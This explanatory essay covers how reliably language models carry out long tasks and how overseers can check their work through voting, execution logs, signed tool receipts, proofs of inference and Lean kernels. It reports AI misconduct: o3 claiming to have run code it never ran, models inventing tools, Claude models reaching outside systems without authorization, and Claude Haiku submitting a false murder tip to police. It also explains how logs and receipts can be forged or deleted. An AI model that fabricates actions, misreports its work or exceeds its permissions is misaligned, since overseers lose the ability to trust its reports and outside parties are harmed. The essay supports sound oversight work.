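The two results are compatible. The models knew the method but couldn't carry it out reliably in text, which also explains why supplying the method didn't help. Even a low error rate could cause the collapse, since a model with 99.7% accuracy per move has only about an even chance of completing 255 moves without a mistake. But a constant error rate doesn't fit all the data. Claude made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with 10 disks, but before move 50 with 12. With a constant rate, the first mistake would come at about the same move on average in both cases.

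### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) reported a perfect solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, and had it make one move per call. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but not a long history of earlier answers. The model returned a move and the resulting position, which ordinary software passed to the next call.

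At every step, the software collected answers until one of them led all others by k votes. Suppose a single answer is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all wrong answers agree. The chance that the right one wins is:

```
P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)
```

If a model gets each step right with probability p = 99.9% and an answer must lead by 3 votes to be accepted, about one step in a billion goes wrong, so the whole solution is right 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the same model would make over 1,000 mistakes. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead.

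The formula assumes that the votes err independently, but Meyerson and colleagues found a few steps with unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one of them needed 18 rounds of voting. To limit shared errors, the software discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because both tended to accompany confused reasoning. This reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

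Voting barely helped in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, probably because all the votes on a turn were based on the same history, including its errors. Cai and colleagues make the general point that extra samples reduce random error but not the systematic error they all share.

The million-step result also depends on favourable conditions. The researchers supplied the strategy, every step had a clear right answer, and the software could compare answers exactly. They acknowledge that a short program would have solved the puzzle with almost no computation, but they chose it to study long execution. They leave open whether important tasks can generally be divided into steps this small. If several calls were used to assess a claimant's honesty, they could agree immediately because they all had the same bias.

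### Errors that stop a program and errors that don't

A checker can only fix the errors it detects. In code, some errors stop the program and others let it continue with a wrong value:

```python
prices = {"lego": 15, "game": 20}

cost = 8 * prices["games"]   # stops: KeyError, there is no entry "games"
cost = 8 * prices["lego"]    # runs: gives 120, but eight games cost 160
```

The software can send the KeyError back to the model, which then corrects the name. The error in the last line is silent. The line returns 120 without raising an exception, and every later line that uses `cost` uses the wrong value. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of error, and half of the errors stop the program and get fixed, all 100 steps are right 61% of the time. The remaining errors are all silent, so a program that has been debugged many times may look more reliable than it is.

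When a model works through a problem in text, no error like Python's KeyError stops it after an invalid step. *BeyondBench* (2025) reproduces an attempt by Qwen3-4B, without reasoning, at the 7-disk Hanoi puzzle, which requires 127 moves. After 22 correct moves, the model wrote that it was putting disk 5 on a peg that held the smaller disk 3, which a simulator would have rejected. It continued with invalid moves for another 40 lines, then stated at move 63 that all the disks had reached the target.

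Developers can turn some silent errors into stopping ones by writing down a condition that the result must satisfy. The lego program with the mistaken total of $200 returned minus one third of a set without an error message. One more line would have stopped it:

```python
assert answer >= 0           # stops: nobody owns fewer than 0 sets
```

This check catches only what the developer thought to forbid. It would accept an answer of 3 sets instead of 2. A similar check would have accepted a program Lyu and colleagues found, which subtracted Martin's two weight changes instead of adding them.

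### When a computation replaces an argument

A model can also draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from the true result of a program that ran correctly. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) studies this with 1,679 competition math problems for which code is useful but not sufficient. GPT-5 selected the problems from four existing collections. When two of the researchers checked a sample, both agreed with 76% of its selections.

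Tool-induced myopia is a failure in which a model with access to a tool narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. The model may test many cases and treat the result as a proof, or skip a derivation because the code returned a plausible number. The term doesn't cover using code for an exact calculation within a full argument.

One problem asks for all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash began with algebra, then wrote a script that tried every pairing up to some limit. The script found the sets starting at 1, 2 and 6. The model wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions" and gave them as its answer, which is correct. But a finite search alone can't rule out larger sets. The proof also needs a short argument that if the smallest number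 is n, the sum of any two of the products exceeds the third by at least (n − 6)(n + 3), which is positive whenever n is above 6. Checking the first six cases would then complete the proof.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues compared seven models with and without their developers' code interpreters on 1,000 of the problems. Besides final answers, they used three measures of reasoning, which they applied only to solutions with correct answers:

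- GPT-5 compared the two solutions to a problem and chose the one with fewer errors.
- GPT-5 counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing.
- A separate model, trained to score mathematical steps, judged whether the steps were sound.

| Average over seven models | Without code (%) | With code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 37.8 | 43.3 |
| Preferred in direct comparison | 52.4 | 47.6 |
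| Reference steps missing | 46.2 | 48.8 |
| Solutions with sound steps | 76.7 | 71.1 |

With code, the models got more answers right but gave somewhat weaker arguments for them. Arithmetic mistakes became rarer, while errors of logic, unproven assumptions and unsuitable strategies became more common in nearly all cases. An interpreter can prevent a multiplication error, but it can't detect when a claim about all n is unjustified.

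The averages don't hold for every model, since GPT-5 preferred the solutions with code for two of the seven, including Claude Opus 4 by 58.6% to 41.3%. Counting missing steps penalizes valid solutions whose steps differ from the reference. Reasoning generally got worse as the number of tool calls rose, but harder problems probably lead to more calls, so the calls may not be the cause. The researchers inspected the ten most suspect solutions from each model by hand and found the failure in 54.3% of them. This supports the measures but doesn't show how common the failure is overall.

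They tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. In one, they instructed the model in the prompt to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. GPT-5 then rated the new solutions better than the old ones 52.7% of the time, but GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to its accuracy without code.

The other remedy was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour one over the other. Both responses in a pair had the same correct answer, but the researchers had the model rewrite part of one so that it relied on the code's output and skipped steps. After training, accuracy was 27.6%, GPT-5 preferred the new solutions 58.2% of the time, and fewer reference steps were missing. But the share of solutions with sound steps fell from 85.9% to 83.3%. The training teaches the model to write more of the derivation, which gives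 an overseer more to check, but the researchers didn't test whether the model uses that derivation to reach its answer.

### Calls to tools that are unsuitable or don't exist

An error can also enter when the model decides which tool to use. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether training for stronger reasoning makes such errors more common. They wrote requests that each required one of 296 specific tools, such as a lookup of the current time in a named village, but withheld that tool. The model had either no tools or only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both conditions, the right response was to say that the request was impossible to fulfil. A judge model counted how often the tested model invented a tool or used the irrelevant one.

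The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools through reinforcement learning. The reward in the last column measures performance on ordinary tasks where suitable tools exist:

| Version of the model | Errors with no tools (%) | Errors with an irrelevant tool (%) | Reward on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
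| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| The same, told to use only the tools provided | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| The same, after preference training | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

Error rates also rose when the researchers trained the model only on GSM8K math problems, which involve no tools, so overfitting to tool use can't be the whole explanation. The model's general ability to follow instructions hardly changed.

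Yin and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to reasoning, because training without it had a much smaller effect. But the model that reasoned first also learned far more about using tools, judging by its reward, so a stronger habit of calling tools may explain part of the increase. The effect was smaller in newer models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. With no tools available, Qwen3-32B went wrong 5.1% of the time without reasoning and 8.8% with it. With an irrelevant tool, the figures were 46.6% and 50.7%.

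Preference training reduced the errors but also lowered the model's reward on ordinary tasks by about a quarter. The experiments covered only single requests, and Yin and colleagues warn that the errors may compound in longer chains of calls. How far they spread would depend partly on the surrounding software. If the software rejects a call to an unknown tool, the run stops or the model tries again. If the model also invents the tool's output, later steps can use a value that no tool returned.

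## What can an overseer check in a record of executed steps?

To catch an invented tool output, an overseer needs a record that the model didn't write, because a model can convincingly describe running a program that never ran. In April 2025 the research nonprofit Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 without giving it any tool for running code. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025) reports that o3 often claimed to have run code anyway. In one conversation it described running a program on a 2021 MacBook Pro and copying the result into the chat. When users challenged such claims, o3 tended to defend them by making up more details.

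An overseer doesn't need a log to doubt that a language model owns a laptop. But many agents have a code tool, so a claim to have run code may well be true. A complete log would settle the question, because a run that never happened would have no entry. The same is true when a model invents a tool, as in Yin and colleagues' experiments.

### What the record contains and who writes it

In an execution record, the software around the model logs which operations ran, with their inputs and outputs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on such records. The material it covers includes the user's instructions, search queries and the documents they returned, tool calls and their outputs, anything the agent stored in memory or read from it, messages between agents, and the final reply.

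The model wrote some of the record itself, including the tool call requests and the final reply. The tool outputs are independent evidence if the software that ran the tool also logged them. That software should log each output before passing it to the model, and should store the log where the agent can't write, because a coding agent that can edit any file on a computer can also edit a log kept there.

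### Checking "the search returned three emails"

Suppose a user asks an agent how many emails Alice has sent this month about a deadline. The agent replies that the search returned three emails from Alice about the deadline. The log, in an invented example, contains this entry:

```
call 7
  tool:    email_search
  input:   from = "Alice", since = "2026-11-01", max_results = 3
  output:  3 messages
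           "Deadline update", "Re: Deadline update", "Lunch on Friday?"
  time:    2026-11-20 09:14:03, took 150 ms
```

The overseer first looks for the search call in the log. If it were missing, either the agent invented the search or the log is incomplete. Here the call is there, so the overseer next compares its input with the request. The sender and date match, but the agent also set `max_results` to 3, so the search would have stopped at three emails even if Alice had sent thirty. The agent's statement about the search is true, but it doesn't answer the user's question.

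The output contains three emails, as the agent claimed, but one seems from its subject line to be about lunch. The overseer would have to open that email to find out whether it mentions the deadline.

Running the search again may prove little, because the mailbox can change. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a replay from a rerun. In a replay, software reloads the saved record and checks that its parts still agree, without running the agent. This can reveal that someone has altered the record. In a rerun, the agent carries out the task again and software compares the two records, which can show whether the same steps still give the same results. In the paper's tests, a replay took 1.3 milliseconds and a rerun took 16.9 seconds. An overseer can do both for a calculation or a fixed set of documents, but may be limited to a replay for a live mailbox.

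Finally, the overseer has to decide whether the reply follows from the output. An agent's loop doesn't guarantee this, because the model writes the reply itself. In this case the reply doesn't follow, because the record supports only "at least three emails from Alice, of which at least two appear to be about the deadline". If the agent had added that Alice seemed worried, the log could have shown which emails the agent retrieved, but someone would still have to read them to judge whether she did.

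### Signed receipts

An overseer can rely on these checks only if no one has changed the log. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that issues a signed receipt for every tool call. The software around the model runs the tool, creates and stores the receipt, and gives the model the tool's output with the receipt's identifier.

A receipt relies on two standard cryptographic tools. The first is a hash, a short fingerprint that a fixed formula computes from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Basu uses the formula SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. The receipt contains one hash of the call's input and one of its output. An overseer who has the original output can hash it again and compare the result with the hash in the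 receipt.

A hash alone doesn't stop forgery, because anyone can change the output and compute a new hash. The second piece is therefore a signature, which only someone with a secret key can compute:

```
signature = HMAC-SHA256( key,  id | tool name | input hash | output hash | time )
```

The software has the key and the model doesn't, so the model can cite receipt 8 as proof of its claim but can't produce a valid signature for a call that never happened. If someone without the key changes a receipt's output hash, the signature no longer matches.

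The receipts form a ledger, with exactly one per call. Software can check whether a receipt the model cites is in the ledger, and can also find calls that the model's reply leaves out. If an agent ran five searches and reported only the one with a convenient result, the ledger would contain four receipts that its reply doesn't cite.

Basu's receipts also list the number of results and key facts, such as the sender's name, so that software can compare them with the reply. The published signature formula doesn't include the number of results, although Basu writes that changing it would invalidate the signature. Someone could therefore change the count in a stored receipt from 3 to 5 without affecting the signature. An overseer would have to recount the results in the original output, whose hash the signature does cover. A developer could fix this by signing every field.

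Deleting a receipt is another way to tamper with the ledger. If each receipt has its own signature and a random identifier, removing one leaves the others valid and creates no visible gap. A common defence is to link the entries:

```
link_i = SHA-256( receipt_i | link_(i−1) )
```

Each link depends on all the receipts before it, so removing the fourth of ten receipts changes every link from the fourth onwards. Anyone who controls the whole log can recompute the links, but an outsider who kept a copy of the latest link would notice the change. Basu's receipt format doesn't include these links.

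The protection a receipt gives also depends on who has the key. With HMAC, the same key creates and checks signatures, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one, including an outside auditor and the company running the agent. With a public-key signature, the company would sign with a private key and auditors would check with a public key that can't create signatures. But the company could still sign a false entry, so receipts protect users from a model's invented claims much better than they protect the public from a dishonest company.

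### How many false claims receipts catch

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 invented scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Each had a user's request, simulated tool outputs and an agent's reply. Basu inserted errors into 1,200 replies, for instance by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails", and left the other 600 correct. The table compares the share of errors that NabaOS caught with the share that a small classifier caught from features of the reply, such as the number of claims and the model's uncertainty about the wording.

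| Inserted error | NabaOS (%) | Classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The reply cites a tool call that never happened | 94.2 | 65 |
| It claims that nothing was found when the tool returned results | 91.3 | 60 |
| It misstates a fact, such as a sender's name | 89.1 | 68 |
| It misstates the number of results | 87.6 | 71 |
| It presents an inference as something the tool returned | 82.3 | 72 |
| It cites a web page that the agent never opened | 78.4 | 58 |

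Overall, Basu reports that NabaOS caught 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the correct replies, while adding less than 15 milliseconds per reply. The classifier caught 68% and wrongly flagged 10%. Asking the model the same question twice and comparing the answers caught 45% and took several seconds.

These figures are only a rough guide. The six kinds of error were equally common, so the rates in the table should average to the overall rate, but they average to about 87%. Basu doesn't explain the difference. NabaOS also missed almost 6% of the invented tool calls, which is surprising because looking up an identifier in a ledger should never fail. The lookup is probably exact, but the software can make mistakes in working out what a reply claims. Basu reports such mistakes in Chinese, where the software sometimes misread large numbers because they are grouped by ten thousands.

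Because Basu inserted the errors, the benchmark also can't measure how often agents make such claims in ordinary use, and real errors may be subtler. The rarer errors are, the less likely a warning is to be correct. Two-thirds of the replies in the benchmark contained an error. If only 20 in 1,000 did, then at Basu's overall rates the system would catch 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag 39 of the 980 correct replies, so about two-thirds of its warnings would be false alarms.

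Besides comparing numbers, NabaOS has the model label each claim in its reply as a tool's output, an inference, a comparison, a statement from an outside source, a report that nothing was found, or a claim without evidence. Basu took the categories from Nyāya, a classical Indian school of philosophy that studied the sources of knowledge. The labels let the system keep a useful inference, such as "Alice seems worried", without presenting it as a fact from the mailbox.

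But these labels are written steps, and between 8% and 15% of replies, depending on the model, didn't include them. A dishonest model could also label every inference as a tool's output. Basu's system can still catch an invented call or a wrong count, because those checks use only the receipts. In the benchmark, claims without any tool evidence were right 71.2% of the time, so a missing receipt is a reason to check a claim but doesn't make it false.

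Receipts also require control over the tool calls. If a company uses another firm's agent for web research, the company's software may receive only the finished report. Basu suggests reopening every cited page, repeating any calculations, and checking important facts against a second source. This takes 200 to 500 milliseconds, and it can fail when a page has changed or blocks the request.

### Proofs that a model ran

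Cryptographers have developed a different kind of evidence, a zero-knowledge proof of inference. Inference here means running a trained model. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. For a language model, the secret is usually its weights:

```
public:   a fingerprint of the weights W, the input x, the output y
secret:   W
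proved:   y = model(W, x)
```

A proof of the executed steps can show that a company used the model it promised. Suppose a regulator approves one version of a medical model and the company later replaces it with a cheaper one. The company couldn't produce a valid proof for the cheaper model's answers, because that model's weights have a different fingerprint from the approved version's. An auditor could check this without obtaining the weights or running the model.

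The proof doesn't show that the output is true. If the input x contains the result "0 emails found" and the model answers that there are three emails, that answer y is still the model's output for x, so the proof is valid. A proof of this statement alone also doesn't show that the search ran, since anyone could have typed the supposed result into the input.

The proofs are also slow to generate. Basu writes that one system, zkAgent, takes minutes to prove a single query, and cites a description of another, zkLLM, as thousands of times slower than running the model. That might be acceptable for auditing a small sample of important decisions, but not for checking every reply from an email assistant.

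Basu concludes that receipts are the better choice for personal agents. That is reasonable for a user who runs the software and distrusts only the model's statements. A regulator who distrusts the company is in a different position, because the company could forge its own receipts but not a proof of which model it ran. Basu also points out that the two methods can work together.

### Connecting a claim to its evidence

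A log may contain a genuine receipt that does not support the claim beside it. For example, an agent could answer a question about October's emails and attach a validly signed receipt for a search of November's. Hu, Hu and colleagues designed a record to prevent such substitutions. It marks the exact characters of the reply that make up a claim and the exact passage in a source that is supposed to support it. It also includes a single hash computed from both of these, the run's events up to the answer, and the version of the source that the agent read. Moving a receipt to another claim or another run changes one of these inputs, so the hash no longer matches.

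The researchers' system detected 1,275 of the 1,280 substitutions they tried. A system with citations and a separate log detected 18% of the attempts to attach a receipt to a different claim. Adding the same run number to the citations and the log raised this to 23%, while the combined record reached 99%. Most of the benefit therefore came from recording which words each piece of evidence belonged to.

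Even then, the passage may not support the claim. Hu and colleagues showed this with a crude test that accepts a passage if it contains at least half of the words in the claim. By that test, "The refund was not approved" supports "The refund was approved", because it contains every word. The test accepted all 16 false claims they wrote to exploit this weakness, although the system had rejected all 144 records with altered hashes, quotations or other structural faults.

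The researchers then tested both methods on 384 pairs of claims and passages that people had judged independently. The crude test accepted 32% of the unsupported claims. A stricter test, which also looked for conflicting numbers, names and statements, accepted 7%. It accepted 9% when the errors were of kinds the researchers had kept out of its development. These rates are low enough to be useful, but deciding whether a passage supports a claim is a judgement about language, and a signature can't make that judgement exact.

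The survey also distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from steps that merely influenced it. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. The overseer wants to know about both, because supporting evidence helps in judging whether the agent was right, and influences help in finding what went wrong. A record that lists only the sources cited in the reply would omit the false memory.

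### LEDGER's graphs

Reading a long log from the beginning is an inefficient way to check one sentence at the end. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, present software that lets a reviewer start from the sentence and work backwards. It runs alongside an agent, copies the session's transcript and builds a graph with three layers:

- Trace Records are the original messages, tool calls and outputs, which ordinary software extracts by fixed rules.
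- Evidence Nodes group records that belong together, such as a command and its output. Files, tables and plots have nodes of their own.
- Workflow Nodes group the evidence into phases, such as inspecting data, running an analysis or validating a result.

Links between the nodes have types. A command *uses* one file and *produces* another, a test checks a change, and a result *supports* a claim.

In one trial, Kim and colleagues had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, clean a file of hourly air-quality readings and describe the typical daily pattern of each main pollutant. The path back from its conclusion looked roughly like this:

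```
claim about the daily pattern
  ← report, hourly table and plot
  ← successful second run of the script
  ← repair of the script
  ← first run, which failed because an optional software package was missing
  ← inspection of the original file
```

A reviewer can open any item on the path. For example, the table of missing readings appears next to the results, so the reviewer can more easily judge whether there was enough data to support them.

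The other trial shows why a report that all tests passed can need checking. Codex added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for networks, that finds a shortest path through a list of points in order. The first version passed its tests. Codex then looked up how the library's other functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and a new test, and ran the tests again. In its final message, Codex reported one passing run. With the graph, a reviewer could see which test covered the ordered path and which covered the safeguard, and therefore what Codex could reasonably claim.

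The upper two layers are less reliable than the records beneath them because a language model groups the records and draws the links. A link labelled *supports* is that model's interpretation, and Kim and colleagues warn that the groupings and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. They keep the original records visible so that reviewers can check the graph against them. Reviewers can therefore use LEDGER to find evidence, but they shouldn't treat its graph as evidence. The researchers demonstrated LEDGER on two sessions and didn't measure whether it helps people find mistakes faster or find more of them.

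### True records of false results

A receipt shows what a tool returned, even if the tool was wrong. If an email server fails to index Alice's latest message, a search for her messages returns three results instead of four, and every signature is still valid. In Basu's benchmark, 98.7% of the claims with the highest rating, "Fully Verified", were correct. Most of the rest were wrong because the tool had returned bad data. Someone who controls the tool could deliberately return false information with a valid receipt.

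Logs can also have gaps. Kim and colleagues collect some of their data through hooks, which notify another program before or after something happens in the agent's software. They warn that hooks may miss some tool calls, so they use the full transcript as their main source. If an agent reports a search that isn't in the log, an overseer needs to know whether the log covers all searches before concluding that the agent made it up.

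The quantity of logs is a problem for large developers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models were taking part in security tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts with internet access that this search missed. Staff came across the set in August while preparing material for METR.

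Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the flagged ones alone. At this scale, another model does most of the overseeing, and people still have to check its judgements.

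Few systems seem to protect their logs against tampering, although the *Singapore Consensus 2026* recommends such protection for agents. Wang and colleagues examined 71 works on agent records and related subjects and found little reporting of tamper-evident logs. Their selection wasn't exhaustive, and commercial systems may have unpublished protections.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

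On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the case among the sensitive forms that Claude submitted on real websites when it shouldn't have.

Claude had been working on an automated test. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), a news article that quotes the company's report, describes the task as "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". On a page about a killing, Claude wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of a suspect.

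Anthropic and the Philadelphia police both had a record of the false tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after Claude submitted it. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. No investigator had received it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

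The log preserved what Claude had sent, but the search for it failed. The software reported no error on July 18, because the page loaded and the form accepted the text. A simple rule could have raised an alarm the same day, such as one that flags every form an agent submits to an outside website during a test. The rule wouldn't need to detect lying, because the log shows that a submission took place. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

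An overseer could also have learned from the record that the tip was false. A language model can't have seen anyone in a Philadelphia street, and the web page gave no description for anyone to match. Like the check on the three emails, this one compares a statement with what the agent had read.

The log of actions doesn't show why Claude submitted the tip. The model may have treated the form as an exercise and written the sort of text that people type into such forms, without representing it as a message to real detectives. Or it may have recognized that the site was real and submitted the tip anyway because the task called for a completed action. The logged page visit and submitted text fit both explanations. Clearer instructions might fix the first problem but wouldn't necessarily fix the second. Any evidence about the motive would have to come from elsewhere, such as the model's reasoning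 text.

### What European law will require

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires any AI system that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The companies that provide these systems and the organizations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise.

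Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The logging duty will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used for listed purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. An ordinary email assistant would normally fall outside both groups.

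Article 12 leaves much of the log's design to the provider. It doesn't require signed receipts, linked entries, or a link from each claim in a reply to its evidence. A provider could comply with records that an overseer would find hard to use.

Six months may also be too short. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip after 72 days, when it would still have been in such a log. But the fourth cybersecurity incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find the transcripts until August. A company that deleted its logs at the six-month minimum would no longer have had those transcripts.

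## How much does a machine-checked proof settle?

An overseer checking a tool call needs a trustworthy log, and even a genuine log may record a false result. A machine-checked proof avoids both problems for the claim it proves, because anyone with the proof file can repeat the check, and the checking program accepts the file only if every inference is valid. No other executed step gives as much assurance. But the check covers only the formal statement in the file, which may not mean what a reader thinks it means.

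### How the kernel checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements together with their proofs. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the problem it addresses as a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result. This is a complete theorem in Lean:

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
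```

The part before `:=` is the statement that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. The part after it is the proof. The assumption `h` contains a proof of p, called `h.1`, and a proof of q, called `h.2`. The angle brackets combine two proofs into a proof of an "and". A small program called the kernel checks that the first item in the brackets proves q and the second proves p. It would have rejected the proof if the items were in the other order.

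Longer proofs consist of many such steps, and people rarely write them all by hand. They use tactics, programs that search for the steps. According to Lean's manual, every tactic has to produce a proof in the core language for the kernel to check, so a bug in a tactic can't make a false theorem pass. The same applies to a language model that writes proofs. The overseer doesn't need to know whether the model is competent or honest, or why it chose a particular line, because none of this affects whether the line is valid.

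The overseer still has to trust four things:

- **The kernel.** A bug in it could let a false proof through.
- **The axioms.** These are the assumptions that the proof uses without proving them.
- **The definitions.** The statement may use words such as "group" or "circuit", whose meaning other files define.
- **The match with the claim.** The formal statement has to mean what the ordinary-language claim means.

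The axioms are the easiest to check. Lean has three standard ones, and a single command lists every axiom a theorem uses. Authors can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. According to Lean's manual, the editor shows a theorem as proved even if an earlier theorem it relies on contains a `sorry`, but the list of axioms reveals the gap.

### A false disproof that two checkers accepted

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel, accepted it.

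The disproof was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), explains that it exploited a missing check in the official kernel, and that a different bug in the old version of nanoda happened to let the same proof through. Three days after publication, another user reduced the trick to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after that report.

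Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, responded that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. He compared such checkers to a spare car that people tow everywhere and that also won't start when they need it. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI model specialized in cybersecurity had found several more bugs in the official kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. The bugs turned up in a deliberate search, not in a proof that someone was relying on, but they show that a second kernel can catch errors the first one misses.

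Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, which is a little circular, and con-leche still depends on the software that compiles and runs it. To reduce the risk from that software, the developers translated con-leche into Rust, another programming language.

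When Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, people checked it with con-leche, as its developer recounts in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Breitner also writes that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to. A false proof now has to pass several kernels, so the kernel is probably no longer the weakest of the four points.

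### When two minus three is zero

A proof can also pass every kernel and still mislead its reader. Suppose a developer wants to show that a shop never sells more than it has in stock:

```lean
theorem never_oversold (stock sold : ℕ) : stock - sold ≥ 0 :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

The symbol ℕ means the natural numbers, which in Lean are 0, 1, 2 and so on. None of them is negative, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. If the shop has 2 lego sets and sells 3, the theorem still holds, because 0 is at least 0. The proof uses only the fact that no natural number is below 0. The developer should have stated `sold ≤ stock`, which nobody can prove without knowing something about how the shop works.

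Division has similar traps. Lean defines division by zero as 0, so `total / refunds ≤ 100`, meant to state that the average refund is at most $100, is true for a record of $500 paid out in 0 refunds. Division of natural numbers also rounds down. In Python, the faulty lego program returned minus one third of a set, which was the only visible sign of its mistake. In Lean, it would return 0, since 200 / 15 gives 13 and 13 − 13 is 0.

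These conventions don't make Lean inconsistent. Every function in Lean must return something for every input, and mathematicians add a condition where they need one. For example, the rule that a − b + b = a requires b to be no greater than a. But the conventions can mislead readers who assume that the symbols have their usual meaning.

The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that fails in the opposite direction. With the names changed, it reads:

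```lean
def fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, k > 2 → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

This statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it doesn't exclude 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, it is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but nobody can prove it, so people will discover the mistake. The mistake in `never_oversold` makes the statement easier to prove, and a successful proof then hides the mistake. An overseer should therefore be most suspicious when a statement that ought to be hard to prove has a very short proof.

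### The proofs of autumn 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with progress on 372 math problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but according to the Xena Project, none of the three withdrawn ones did.

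The withdrawals are weak evidence for the value of Lean. All three came from a single mistake, and 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a mistake in a random manuscript would more likely than not have been in one without Lean. The better reason to think Lean would have helped is that its kernel would not have accepted a step that depended on the wrong sign. The model would have had to find a valid argument or leave the proof unfinished.

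But a paper's Lean code may not cover its main result. The Xena Project counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that for around 38 of them, or about one in eight, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers, not that it covered their main results.

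In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem from the late 1970s. The theorem is that no method using only a modest number of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent for large grids of numbers. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that both proofs came with Lean versions. Besides having a second check of the proof, an auditor could try to prove in Lean that the two formal statements are equivalent, if the companies wrote their definitions separately. Such a proof would make it less likely that either statement misstates the problem, though both could still share a mistake.

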